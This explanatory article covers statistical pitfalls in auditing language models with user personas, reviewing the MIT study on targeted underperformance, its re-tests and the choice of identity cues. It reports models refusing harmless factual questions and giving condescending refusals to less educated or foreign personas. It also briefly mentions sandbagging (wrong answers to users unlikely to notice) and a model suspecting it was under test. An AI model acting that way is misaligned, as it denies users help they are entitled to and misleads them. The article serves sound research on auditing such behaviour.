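# Statistical pitfalls in auditing language models with persona prompts

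## What a persona audit is and what it measures

A persona audit is an experiment on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter keeps a question fixed, changes only what the prompt (the text that the model receives) states or implies about a person, and compares the answers. Most of these audits look for unequal treatment, such as worse information, more refusals or a different tone when the person seems to be poorly educated, foreign, female or Black. The issue has become practical because chatbots like ChatGPT can now store a user's name and other details from one conversation and use them in the next.

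In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked Claude Opus on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, with and without a short biography of the user before the question. The model answered correctly when there was no biography and when the biography described a highly educated user, such as a Boston neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate who played the violin. When the user was a villager with little schooling who liked fishing, folk music and old cars, the model declined to answer, called the subject "a personal medical matter" and suggested talking about something else.

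In a persona audit, the bare question is the baseline. Each biography is a user persona, a description of the person asking, and the fixed arrangement (biography first, question second) is the template. A single refusal is weak evidence because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and a refusal on the next. Auditors therefore run hundreds or thousands of questions and compare averages.

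### The idea came from hiring experiments

Economists were already auditing employers this way. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs. They randomly assigned each CV a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Ordinary labour statistics can't settle whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that the statistics don't record. In this study the names were assigned at random, so they must have caused the difference in callbacks.

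Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged three limits of their study. They signaled race only through names, and some employers may have missed the signal. People with distinctive names may not be typical of their group. The study also measured callbacks rather than job offers. Each of these limits has a counterpart in persona audits.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9 points. If language models vary like that, and there is no reason to assume they don't, a gap in one model is weak evidence about another.

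In 2022, Perez and colleagues applied the idea to the users of a language model in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. According to Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Perez's team put biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The concern was that a model might give wrong answers to people who seem unable to recognise the right one, which Perez's team called sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the experiment had no baseline. Without answers to the same questions with no biography, a gap between two users could mean that the model does worse for one or better for the other.

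### Three things called a persona

The persona in a prompt can be the user ("I am a refugee"), a role for the model to play ("You are a refugee"), or a third person who takes no part in the conversation ("Score this refugee's job application"). Researchers use the same word for all three, and the labels in the literature don't always distinguish them. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) separates role-playing by the model from adaptation to the user. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 studies, lists "I am" and "You are" prompts as different types but classifies both as role-play.

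A bad result means something different in each case. If a prompt tells the model "You are a child of six", a wrong answer in physics may be an accurate portrayal. If the user says "I am a refugee", they haven't asked the model to play a role, so a wrong answer is bad service. If the model gives a refugee's job application a low score, it is judging someone who may be harmed by the score and never see the conversation. Small changes in wording can change which case a prompt belongs to. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) contrasts "You are a Hispanic woman", where the model answers as the persona, with "Think of a Hispanic woman", where it answers about her.

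Results sometimes carry over between prompts that describe the user and prompts that assign the model a role. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) put political statements to several models with prompts of the form "I am" or "You are" followed by the name of a German politician, and the two forms shifted the answers in similar ways. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions, using open models that are now old. "You are talking to a lawyer" gave slightly better accuracy than "You are a lawyer".

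*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) scored models' environmental attitudes on two scales from 0 to 10 and measured how far six professional personas moved the scores from the baseline. Giving the model a role, as in "You are a CFO", moved GPT-5.2's scores by an average distance of 1.28, while describing the user, as in "I am a CFO", moved them by 0.74. For Grok 4.1 the figures were 2.03 and 1.63. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved less for roles (1.68) than for users (1.93). Someone who had tested only roles would have wrongly picked Grok, rather than Claude, as the model most easily swayed by its user. Three models and six personas are a small sample, but they are enough to show that one kind of test can't substitute for the other.

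A change of task can exaggerate the difference between giving the model a persona and giving the user one. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave models roles such as "You are a migrant" in a multiple-choice test, and only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were statistically significant. When the persona was a user asking what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons were. The task and the statistical test changed along with the persona, so we can't tell whether the higher rate came from giving the persona to the user or from one of the other changes.

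For third persons, the case rests more on argument than on measurement. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, note that a model could pass every test of how it judges Black job applicants and still give vaguer career advice to users who seem low-status. They conclude that a score on one kind of audit cannot replace a score on the other. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, call fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and suggest that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. If so, an audit of CV screening tests the less common use.

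### What auditors count

The simplest outcome is accuracy, the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Another is the refusal rate, the share that it does not answer. If auditors divide the correct answers by all the questions, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues do, accuracy also falls when the model refuses a question it would have answered correctly, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

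Tone is harder to score than recommendations, which often come as numbers that need no interpretation, such as a suggested salary in dollars. To score tone, auditors can count hedging words or rate a reply as warm, deferential or condescending. Abeliuk and colleagues advise choosing the outcomes before the experiment, because an auditor who measures ten outcomes and reports only the two that differed will appear to find bias in nearly any model.

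Whatever the outcome, the disparity between two personas is a difference of averages over the same questions. Let $a_i$ be the score on question $i$ under persona A and $b_i$ the score under persona B, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Over $n$ questions the disparity is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i) = \bar{a} - \bar{b}.$$

For refusals, 1 stands for a refusal. For salaries, the scores are dollars. The formula stays the same.

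### Reading the numbers

Suppose an auditor puts the same 1,000 questions to one model under four biographies, which combine more or less schooling with native or non-native English. The model answers these shares correctly (the figures are invented):

| | Native English | Non-native English |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 90% | 88% |
| Less schooling | 87% | 79% |

Among native speakers, the disparity between users with more and less schooling is 3 points. To judge whether chance could have produced it, the auditor has to compare the answers question by question. Suppose the model answered 930 questions equally well for both users, got 50 right only for the user with more schooling, and got 20 right only for the user with less. The disparity is then (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 points, and the auditor still has to estimate how much that figure would vary by chance.

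The standard error measures that bounce: it is the typical distance between the disparity in one audit and the true disparity. "True" here refers to an imaginary larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the similar questions one might have asked. Miller's formula compares two models on the same questions, and it works just as well for one model under two personas. With $d_i = a_i - b_i$,

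$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - D)^2}.$$

In the example, the standard error is 0.83 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured disparity, here from 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true disparity.

The p-value is the probability of a disparity at least this large, in either direction, if the true disparity were zero. Here it is about 0.0003. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

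The uncertainty in a disparity depends heavily on the number of questions. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the disparity would still be 3 points, but the interval would run from −2.2 to 8.2 and the p-value would be around 0.25. Even a single score is imprecise on a short test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy on 164 questions, which means an interval of nearly 8 points either way.

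People often misread these quantities, even when they have statistical training. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found recurring errors. One is to read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that there is no effect, when the calculation assumes that there is none. Another is to take "significant" to mean "large". With 20,000 questions, a disparity of half a point could easily be statistically significant even though few users would notice it.

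A main effect is the average effect of one trait across the values of the other. In the table, less schooling lowers the percentage by 3 points among native speakers and 9 among non-native speakers, so its main effect is a drop of 6 points. An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not predict. Starting from 90%, less schooling alone takes off 3 points and non-native English alone takes off 2, which predicts 85% for a user with both traits. The table shows 79%, so the interaction is a further drop of 6 points. This estimate has its own standard error, which the auditor must calculate before drawing conclusions from it.

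### What an audit can claim

The headline "Chatbots give worse answers to less educated people" could describe any of three claims, and evidence that supports the most modest one can be far too weak to support the other two.

A persona audit can support the modest claim that a specific persona text changed a specific model's answers. This requires a fixed template, identical questions, a named model version and enough answers to distinguish the disparity from noise. The invented audit above would support the claim for the two native speakers. This causal finding is useful because a user's hobbies should not affect the answer to a biology question, but it covers only those two biographies and that one model.

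A broader claim is that the group label changes answers in general. The neuroscientist and the villager differ in schooling, but also in profession, nationality, hobbies and command of English, and any of these could have caused the refusal. To support this claim, the auditor would need many biographies for each group, with the other details varied or held equal, as well as several wordings of the prompt and several models. Adding more questions would not be enough, because the standard error above covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. It would be just as small if the auditor had written one very odd biography.

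An audit's results also depend on the cue, which is the way a prompt conveys the user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared answers for Black and White users across three tasks and three models. When the cue was a name or past conversations, the average difference tended to be close to zero, and the conclusion about a disparity often depended on which cue was used. An audit with a single cue would have got the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases.

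The strongest claim is that real members of the group are treated worse. To support it, auditors need to know what these people ask, how they write and how they reveal who they are, since few begin by describing themselves. Batzner and colleagues found that only 35% of the studies they reviewed discuss whether their personas represent real people. Eloundou and colleagues came closer than most by taking real requests to ChatGPT and varying the user's name, but they acknowledge that this misses differences between groups in writing style and topic, and that they cannot determine how the differences in responses affect people in the real world.

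Calling a response "worse" also requires an argument. Some readers may feel slighted by a simpler explanation, while others are relieved to get one. In the same study, a chatbot might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, which some people would call a stereotype and others a decent guess.

An audit can't show that a model serves a group well just by finding that a persona sentence doesn't change its answers. A model might completely ignore the sentence "I left school at fourteen" and still serve people who left school at fourteen badly because of how they phrase their questions.

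## What the main studies found and how the findings fared when re-tested

Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the team behind the ovulation example, released their study as a preprint in June 2024 and presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. They concluded that language models give less accurate and less truthful answers to users who have little education, speak poor English or come from outside the United States. Their tables support this fairly well for Claude 3 Opus, but the results for GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B are much more mixed.

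### How the MIT study worked

The team used multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Each model received a standing instruction to answer only with one of the choices, then a biography (except in the baseline), then the question. The team marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused, counting it as refused if it endorsed none of the choices. They ran every experiment four times.

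The first of three sets of biographies varied education and English proficiency. It contained the Boston neuroscientist, the Russian villager, an astrophysicist from Mumbai with halting English, and a Texan called Jimmy who "didn't get much schoolin'". The team adapted the neuroscientist's biography from Perez's experiment and asked GPT-4 to write the other three, requesting, for example, a person who was "very uneducated and speaks poor English".

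The second set isolated education with two pairs of users, one from the United States and one from Iran. Each pair had a more educated and a less educated user, with identical hobbies and nearly identical language.

The third set compared the United States, Iran and China, with a man's and a woman's name for each. For the educated users, the team took biographies of real doctoral students from university websites and changed the names, countries and institutions. It could not find suitable biographies of less educated people, so it had GPT-4 adapt one biography to each country.

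To compare each biography with the baseline, the team used a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts of right and wrong answers differ from those expected if the biography made no difference. The team marked any result with p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. The p-values also depend on whether the four runs count as separate observations, a problem discussed in the section on counting.

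### Accuracy by education and country

With the first set, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. For GPT-4 and Llama 3, the drop for less educated users was significant only on the 437 questions that TruthfulQA classes as adversarial, meaning they target a model's weaknesses. On SciQ, Claude did worse for both less educated users. Llama 3 showed weaker evidence of a drop for the less educated non-native speaker, and GPT-4's small declines for less educated users were not significant.

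The second set gives the cleanest view of education, because almost nothing else changed within a pair. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.00 | 79.93 | 79.07 | 80.42 | 80.17 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.17 | 95.40 | 96.20 | 96.00 | 95.40 |
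| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.11 | 48.47 | 45.65 | 48.35 | 50.06 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.70 | 67.44 | 74.27 | 76.98 | 66.03 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.17 | 76.50 | 74.05 | 77.36 | 66.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.60 | 94.10 | 91.70 | 94.80 | 69.30 |

Claude was less accurate for the less educated user in both countries. On SciQ, the gap between more and less educated users was 2.4 points for Americans and 25.5 points for Iranians. Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe such effects as compounded, but that is a claim about an interaction between education and country, which needs its own test. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and none of its eight scores differed significantly from the baseline.

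Llama 3's results don't fit the headline finding, and a penalty for low status alone can't explain them. On SciQ, its accuracy fell by more than 11 points with every biography, and it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, three of the four biographies raised its accuracy by the study's own test, and the less educated Iranian got the best answers.

The next table gives the results of the third set, again as percentages of correct answers. Each figure is the average of the man's and the woman's scores, to keep the table readable.

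| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | China, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated | China, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 41.9 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
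| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 |

GPT-4 scored two to three points below its baseline on SciQ for less educated users, whatever their country, and the differences were significant. Llama 3 scored 13 to 15 points lower for the same users. These results are the study's best evidence that low education affected models other than Claude.

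Claude answered 82.19% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly for the educated Chinese man, significantly more than with no biography, but it did worse than that baseline for both educated Iranians. Any claim that Claude does worse for users from outside the US therefore depends heavily on the results for Iran. Claude also did significantly worse for women than for men on TruthfulQA and, among less educated users, on SciQ as well.

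Some scores differ between the two tables where they should be similar. Llama 3 scored 67.44% on SciQ for an educated American in the second set and 89.7% for one in the third, a gap of 22 points. Claude scored 69.3% for one less educated Iranian and 80% for two others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that they found no systematic differences between real and synthetic biographies, which is hard to reconcile with the Llama 3 figures.

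Later accounts of the finding left out these complications. The university's press article, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (MIT News, 2026), reported significant drops for less educated and non-native users "across all three models and both datasets". GPT-4's SciQ results with the first two sets contradict that. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a paper on how models respond to dialect, likewise reports that the MIT study found a significant reduction in all three models.

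### Refusals and condescension

The refusal rates show an even narrower pattern. These are the percentages of questions that each model refused, averaged over both tests:

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
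| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

The only figure that stands out is Claude's refusal rate for less educated foreign users, which was about three times its baseline rate for the question alone. Claude refused less educated Americans slightly less often than the baseline, and the other two models refused every type of user less often than the baseline.

Refusals probably explain much of Claude's lost accuracy for those foreign users. Claude's accuracy averaged about 11 points below the baseline for the five less educated Iranian and Chinese biographies in the accuracy tables, and it refused less educated foreigners 7 points more often than its baseline rate. If Claude would have answered all the extra refused questions correctly, refusals account for roughly two thirds of the drop. This estimate is rough because the refusal rate also covers the Russian villager, whose accuracy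 appears only in a chart.

Claude's refusals to less educated users from Iran or Russia clustered around nuclear power, anatomy, women's health, weapons, drugs, Judaism and the 9/11 attacks. One SciQ question was about what type of bomb puts a much larger share of its output into heat than conventional bombs do. Claude told the Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and offered to talk about fishing instead. When the prompt had no biography, Claude answered "nuclear" and explained why.

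The study found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. For highly educated users, and for the other models, the share was below 1%. The paper is easy to misread as giving a share of all Claude's answers to less educated users, but MIT News states more plainly that the figure comes from an analysis of the refusals. If the share was the same for less educated foreigners, whom Claude refused on 10.9% of questions, about 5% of all their questions drew a condescending refusal, which is still a bad result.

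Even this denominator is a little uncertain. Poole-Dayan and colleagues list examples of condescending replies in the preprint's appendix, and several of them answer the question. In one, Claude correctly tells the villager, in mock-Russian English, that "Bar graph is right answer". Either the team analysed some replies that were not refusals, or it classed some clumsy answers as refusals.

The examples also raise doubts about what Claude was doing. Asked about investing, it answered as the villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude seems to have taken the biography as a role to play, so some of what looks like mockery of the user may come from confusing the user with the role. A user would have every right to be offended either way, but this confusion may need a different remedy from condescension toward villagers.

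The two versions of the study report the same figures but differ in their caveats. In the preprint, the team admits that its generated biographies are caricatures, "which may exaggerate results". It also says it chose countries where it expected different treatment, partly because of patterns its members had noticed when using these models. Choosing countries this way is sensible for finding a problem but won't show reliably how common it is. In the AAAI version, the team still warns that language models caricature the people they simulate, but it no longer says this may have exaggerated the results, and it cites research on human prejudice to justify its choices. The AAAI version is more useful in one respect, because it gives the exact dated versions of GPT-4 and Claude.

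### What counts as a replication

A direct replication collects new data using the same materials and procedure, so anyone attempting one needs to know the exact versions used in the original study. If it fails, the original result may have been a fluke or a mistake. A conceptual replication tests the same idea by other means, such as new personas, questions or models. It can show that a finding holds more widely, but if it fails, the cause may be any of the changes. A reanalysis applies different calculations to the existing data. It can reveal a badly chosen statistical test, but it can't reveal problems with the materials, such as a badly written persona biography.

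Persona audits have an unusual weakness because the model being tested can become unavailable. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus run on their makers' servers, so when a company retires one of them, nobody outside the company can collect new answers from it to replicate a study directly. Researchers can keep a copy of Llama 3, which reduces this risk. Running the old prompts on a newer model shows whether the problem exists now, which may be more useful to know, but not whether the original measurement was right.

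A study can still be reanalyzed after its model is retired if the researchers published every answer. Percentages in a table are not enough, because a paired comparison needs the result for each question. Psychological testing of language models has a related problem. In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found that much early work could not be reproduced outside its exact settings, which were often poorly documented. Their software stores an experiment's models, prompt, personas and settings in one file that others can run.

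As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the MIT study or tested its biographies and questions on models released in 2025 or 2026. The existing re-tests are conceptual replications, and some are only loosely related to the original.

### A broad re-test of persona-driven refusals

The largest of these studies, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), examined how much of the variation in false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) comes from the persona and how much from other choices that researchers make. It tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

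In three tasks, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive a text is. The team wrote nine paraphrases of each prompt by combining three phrasings with three degrees of pressure to answer. Running every persona with every paraphrase would have taken 135 prompts per text, so the team drew ten random combinations for each text, a method known as Monte Carlo sampling. Random draws give every persona a similar mix of texts and paraphrases, so a persona's average refusal rate approximates the rate from running every combination, with far fewer prompts. Each model still answered 127,010 prompts. To detect refusals, the team matched the openings of replies against a list of phrases.

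Refusal rates differed greatly between models. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the prompts with a persona, Llama 3 8B refused 23.45%, and Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. The average refusal rate across models was 1.37% for the logical task, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness. Average rates by persona ranged from 4.24% for an able-bodied person to 14.67% for a Black person.

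To rank the four factors, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a sensitivity index. For an outcome with two values, such as refusal or no refusal, their index for a factor $X$ comes down to

$$\iota(X) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|p_x - p|}{2p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the overall refusal rate, $p_x$ is the rate when the factor has the value $x$ (say, when the model is Llama 2 13B), and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the factor's values. The index is 0 if the factor makes no difference to the rate and 1 if it fully determines whether the model refuses. The model came first, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. The team concluded that researchers have overestimated persona effects, which might be due to other factors.

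That conclusion is partly right, because several earlier reports of persona-driven refusals came from Llama 2 models, which turn out to be extreme cases. Anyone who generalised from these models to all language models overestimated the problem.

But the ranking can't show that a disparity within one model is small, or that it comes from something other than the persona. Suppose one model refuses 1% of requests when the persona is Christian and 5% when it is Muslim, while a second model refuses 60% for both. The index is 0.66 for the model and 0.02 for the persona, yet the first model refuses the Muslim persona five times as often as the Christian one. The second model's high refusal rate doesn't reduce that disparity for users of the first. The index also depends on which models the researchers included.

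Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared prompts with and without a persona on the offensiveness task. Adding a persona raised the refusal rate by 12.38 percentage points for Llama 2 13B, 14.08 for Llama 3 8B, 17.27 for Qwen 1.5 32B, 13.15 for Gemma 2 9B and 3.78 for Gemma 2 27B. Six models almost never refused with either kind of prompt. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than their predecessors, but the Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models.

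The team also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a refusal when the others stay the same. The coefficient for a Black persona was 2.62 relative to an atheist persona, so the odds of a refusal were $e^{2.62}$, or about 14, times as high. A White persona had the second-highest coefficient among the personas, 2.18. The models would produce this pattern if they avoided the subject of race, but not if they served disadvantaged groups worse.

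The wording of the prompts makes that explanation more likely. A typical one asks, "Would a Black person classify the following text as" offensive or not offensive? The persona here is a third person whose opinion the model has to guess. Refusing to guess what Black people find offensive may be a reasonable way to avoid stereotyping, and it doesn't deprive a Black user of anything. The comparison with the persona-free prompts has a similar flaw, because those prompts ask the model to classify the text itself, so removing the persona also changes the question.

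The study gives strong reason not to generalize from one model and one task. It is a weak test of the MIT finding, because it includes no users, biographies or factual questions and leaves out education, nationality and command of English.

### Re-tests with users who ask factual questions

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, came much closer to the MIT design. They compared six models' answers to questions from five factual tests, with and without a short description of the user before the question. Some descriptions fitted the question, and others came at random from a large collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask about the history of biology. Unlike the MIT team, they also instructed the models to be objective and answer accurately.

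The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no persona and with an unrelated persona. PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | PubMedQA, no persona | PubMedQA, unrelated persona | TriviaQA, no persona | TriviaQA, unrelated persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.17 | 18.05 | 87.60 | 59.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.15 | 44.13 | 92.78 | 92.27 |
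| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.44 | 45.12 | 89.05 | 88.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.12 | 41.78 | 93.31 | 93.31 |

Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same generation as the Claude model in the MIT study, became far less accurate when the user's background was unrelated to the question. The three newer models had much smaller drops, though all three still lost significant accuracy on PubMedQA.

This suggests another reading of the MIT results, in which the personas who mentioned fishing and old cars may have fared worse partly because those interests were unrelated to the questions, whereas a neuroscientist's work is related to a science question. An orthodontist is neither poor nor uneducated, but one of the models declined to tell an orthodontist which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, because geography lay outside dentistry. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 questions on which the unrelated persona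 had changed whether the answer was correct. In 565 cases, the reply mentioned a mismatch between the person and the topic, and in 206 the model refused on the ground that the question was irrelevant to the user. Claude 3 Opus gave the Russian villager a similar reason when it declined the ovulation question.

Mismatch can't fully explain the result, because the MIT team's second set kept the hobbies identical and Claude still did worse for the less educated user. Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's apparent reading level. On PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 40.79% of the questions correctly for advanced readers and 31.03% for beginners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap on that test was about one point and not significant, but on GPQA, a test of expert-level science, it scored 53.76% for advanced readers and 48.52% for beginners, a significant difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant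 gap.

Models sometimes answered apparent experts less accurately. On PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 49.2% of the time when the user was presented as a school pupil preparing a science project and 44.62% when the user was presented as a senior specialist. The general claim that models answer less educated people less accurately therefore doesn't hold here, even though this model is closely related to the one for which the MIT evidence is strongest.

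Telling the model to be objective also weakened the effect. Before the main experiment, Akpinar and colleagues tried the prompts with and without this instruction. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, an unrelated persona changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22.14% of its original level without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the change shrank only from 89.16% to 57.93%. Companies that build products on these models usually add their own instructions, so an audit of a model without them may find a disparity that the products' users never encounter.

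Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) separately re-tested the MIT claim about English in *Lost in Translation*. They dropped the biography and varied the English of the request itself. They took real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They compared the replies of 34 open-weight models. Improving an aspect of the prompt's English, such as its organisation or vocabulary, by one point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

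The result points in the same direction as the MIT finding, and the method is closer to how non-native speakers reveal themselves, but the cause may be different. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the requests hardly carried over into the replies, while weak organisation, thin vocabulary and poorly developed ideas did. A vague request also gives any reader less to work with. Non-native speakers could therefore get worse answers without any bias against them as people. Another model scored the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores (a correlation of 0.55), so small effects deserve some caution.

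### Newer models

There is less evidence on models from 2025 and 2026, and it comes from other tasks. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) placed user profiles in the models' memory and tested how well the models understood emotions. The profiles significantly changed the performance of 11 out of 15 models, nearly always for the worse, and several of the better models did worse for disadvantaged users than for wealthy, well-connected ones. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), the user's identity changed the behaviour of 24 recent models even on tasks unrelated to it, and newer versions were not consistently less affected. However, the users in that study were prominent people in AI, not members of a vulnerable group.

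Re-running the MIT questions on today's models could easily show no differences simply because the questions are too easy. In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), models answered school mathematics questions in the role of richer and poorer students. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every question right in every role, so no difference could appear. SciQ is close to that ceiling, since GPT-4 answered 96.17% of it correctly with no biography. New audits need harder questions and outcomes other than accuracy. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model gave career advice to users of different identities. Neither model refused anyone, fully or partly, and the replies were of similar length, but their tone varied with the user's identity.

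## Choosing how the prompt conveys identity and what to compare it with

An auditor can convey group membership in a prompt only through words that suggest it, and those words always suggest other things too. The description of the Boston neuroscientist, for example, also mentioned playing the violin. Some of these side effects cancel out when the auditor compares two prompts that share them, so auditors should choose the cue and the comparison together.

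### What each cue brings with it

A stated label ("I am Black", or a note in the chatbot's memory that the user is a Black man) adds the fewest extra details, but it is conspicuous and may lead the model to treat race as relevant to the answer. According to Abeliuk and colleagues, some auditors avoid stated labels because mentioning race directly can trigger safeguards that mask the model's usual behaviour.

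A label can also make the model suspect that it is being tested. In the study of user awareness mentioned in the last section, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude that the user's job was to test it for misaligned behaviour. For some of these invented users, Claude's reasoning mentioned a possible test in up to 48% of responses. The label lowered Claude's stated confidence in predictions of its own behaviour by 3.8 percentage points, but by only 1.7 points when the researchers switched the reasoning off. A label like "Black" should raise this suspicion less often, because it has nothing to do with testing AI.

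A biography conveys many details besides the identity being tested, and the model can react to any of them. The prompt that *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used to generate personas asked for 15 attributes, including hobbies, personality, diet, a pet and "one quirk". The model can also react to a biography's tone. The Texan Jimmy's biography, for example, stated in non-standard grammar that he lacked schooling. A job title can convey interests as well as status. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a high-status title, vice-president of strategy at a consulting firm, which also conveys an interest in strategy. That interest may be a good reason to answer differently.

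The prompt in *The Personalization Mirage* also called for some personas who defied their occupation's stereotype. Auditors could do the same. If half the neuroscientists fish and half the villagers play the violin, hobbies can't explain a difference between the two groups.

Even a name on its own suggests class, age and origin as well as race and gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, by Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, includes Shlomo, Stavros and Seamus in one list of names typical of White American men. The matching list for Black women includes Hattie, Mamie and Bessie, which sound like names from an older generation.

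Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open models complete sentences such as "_ is going to a 20th high school reunion" with one of two first names. Leaving aside the order of the names, gender influenced the choice most, followed by the name's generation, its popularity and, last, race. The task doesn't involve a user, so it provides little evidence about how well models serve users with different names. But if the Black names in an audit are rarer than the White ones, a difference attributed to race could be an effect of rarity.

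Language models read text in units called tokens, and names also differ in how many tokens they take up. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens made little difference to which name their models chose. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) studied the question with 200 pairs of names, one a single token and the other split into several, matched on frequency, length and strength of demographic association. Auditors could match their names in the same way.

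Abeliuk and colleagues defend using names that signal both ethnicity and class. They argue that real names carry both signals, and that separating them would make an audit tidier but less realistic. This defence is fair if the conclusion is about the names, but an auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about race alone also needs another cue.

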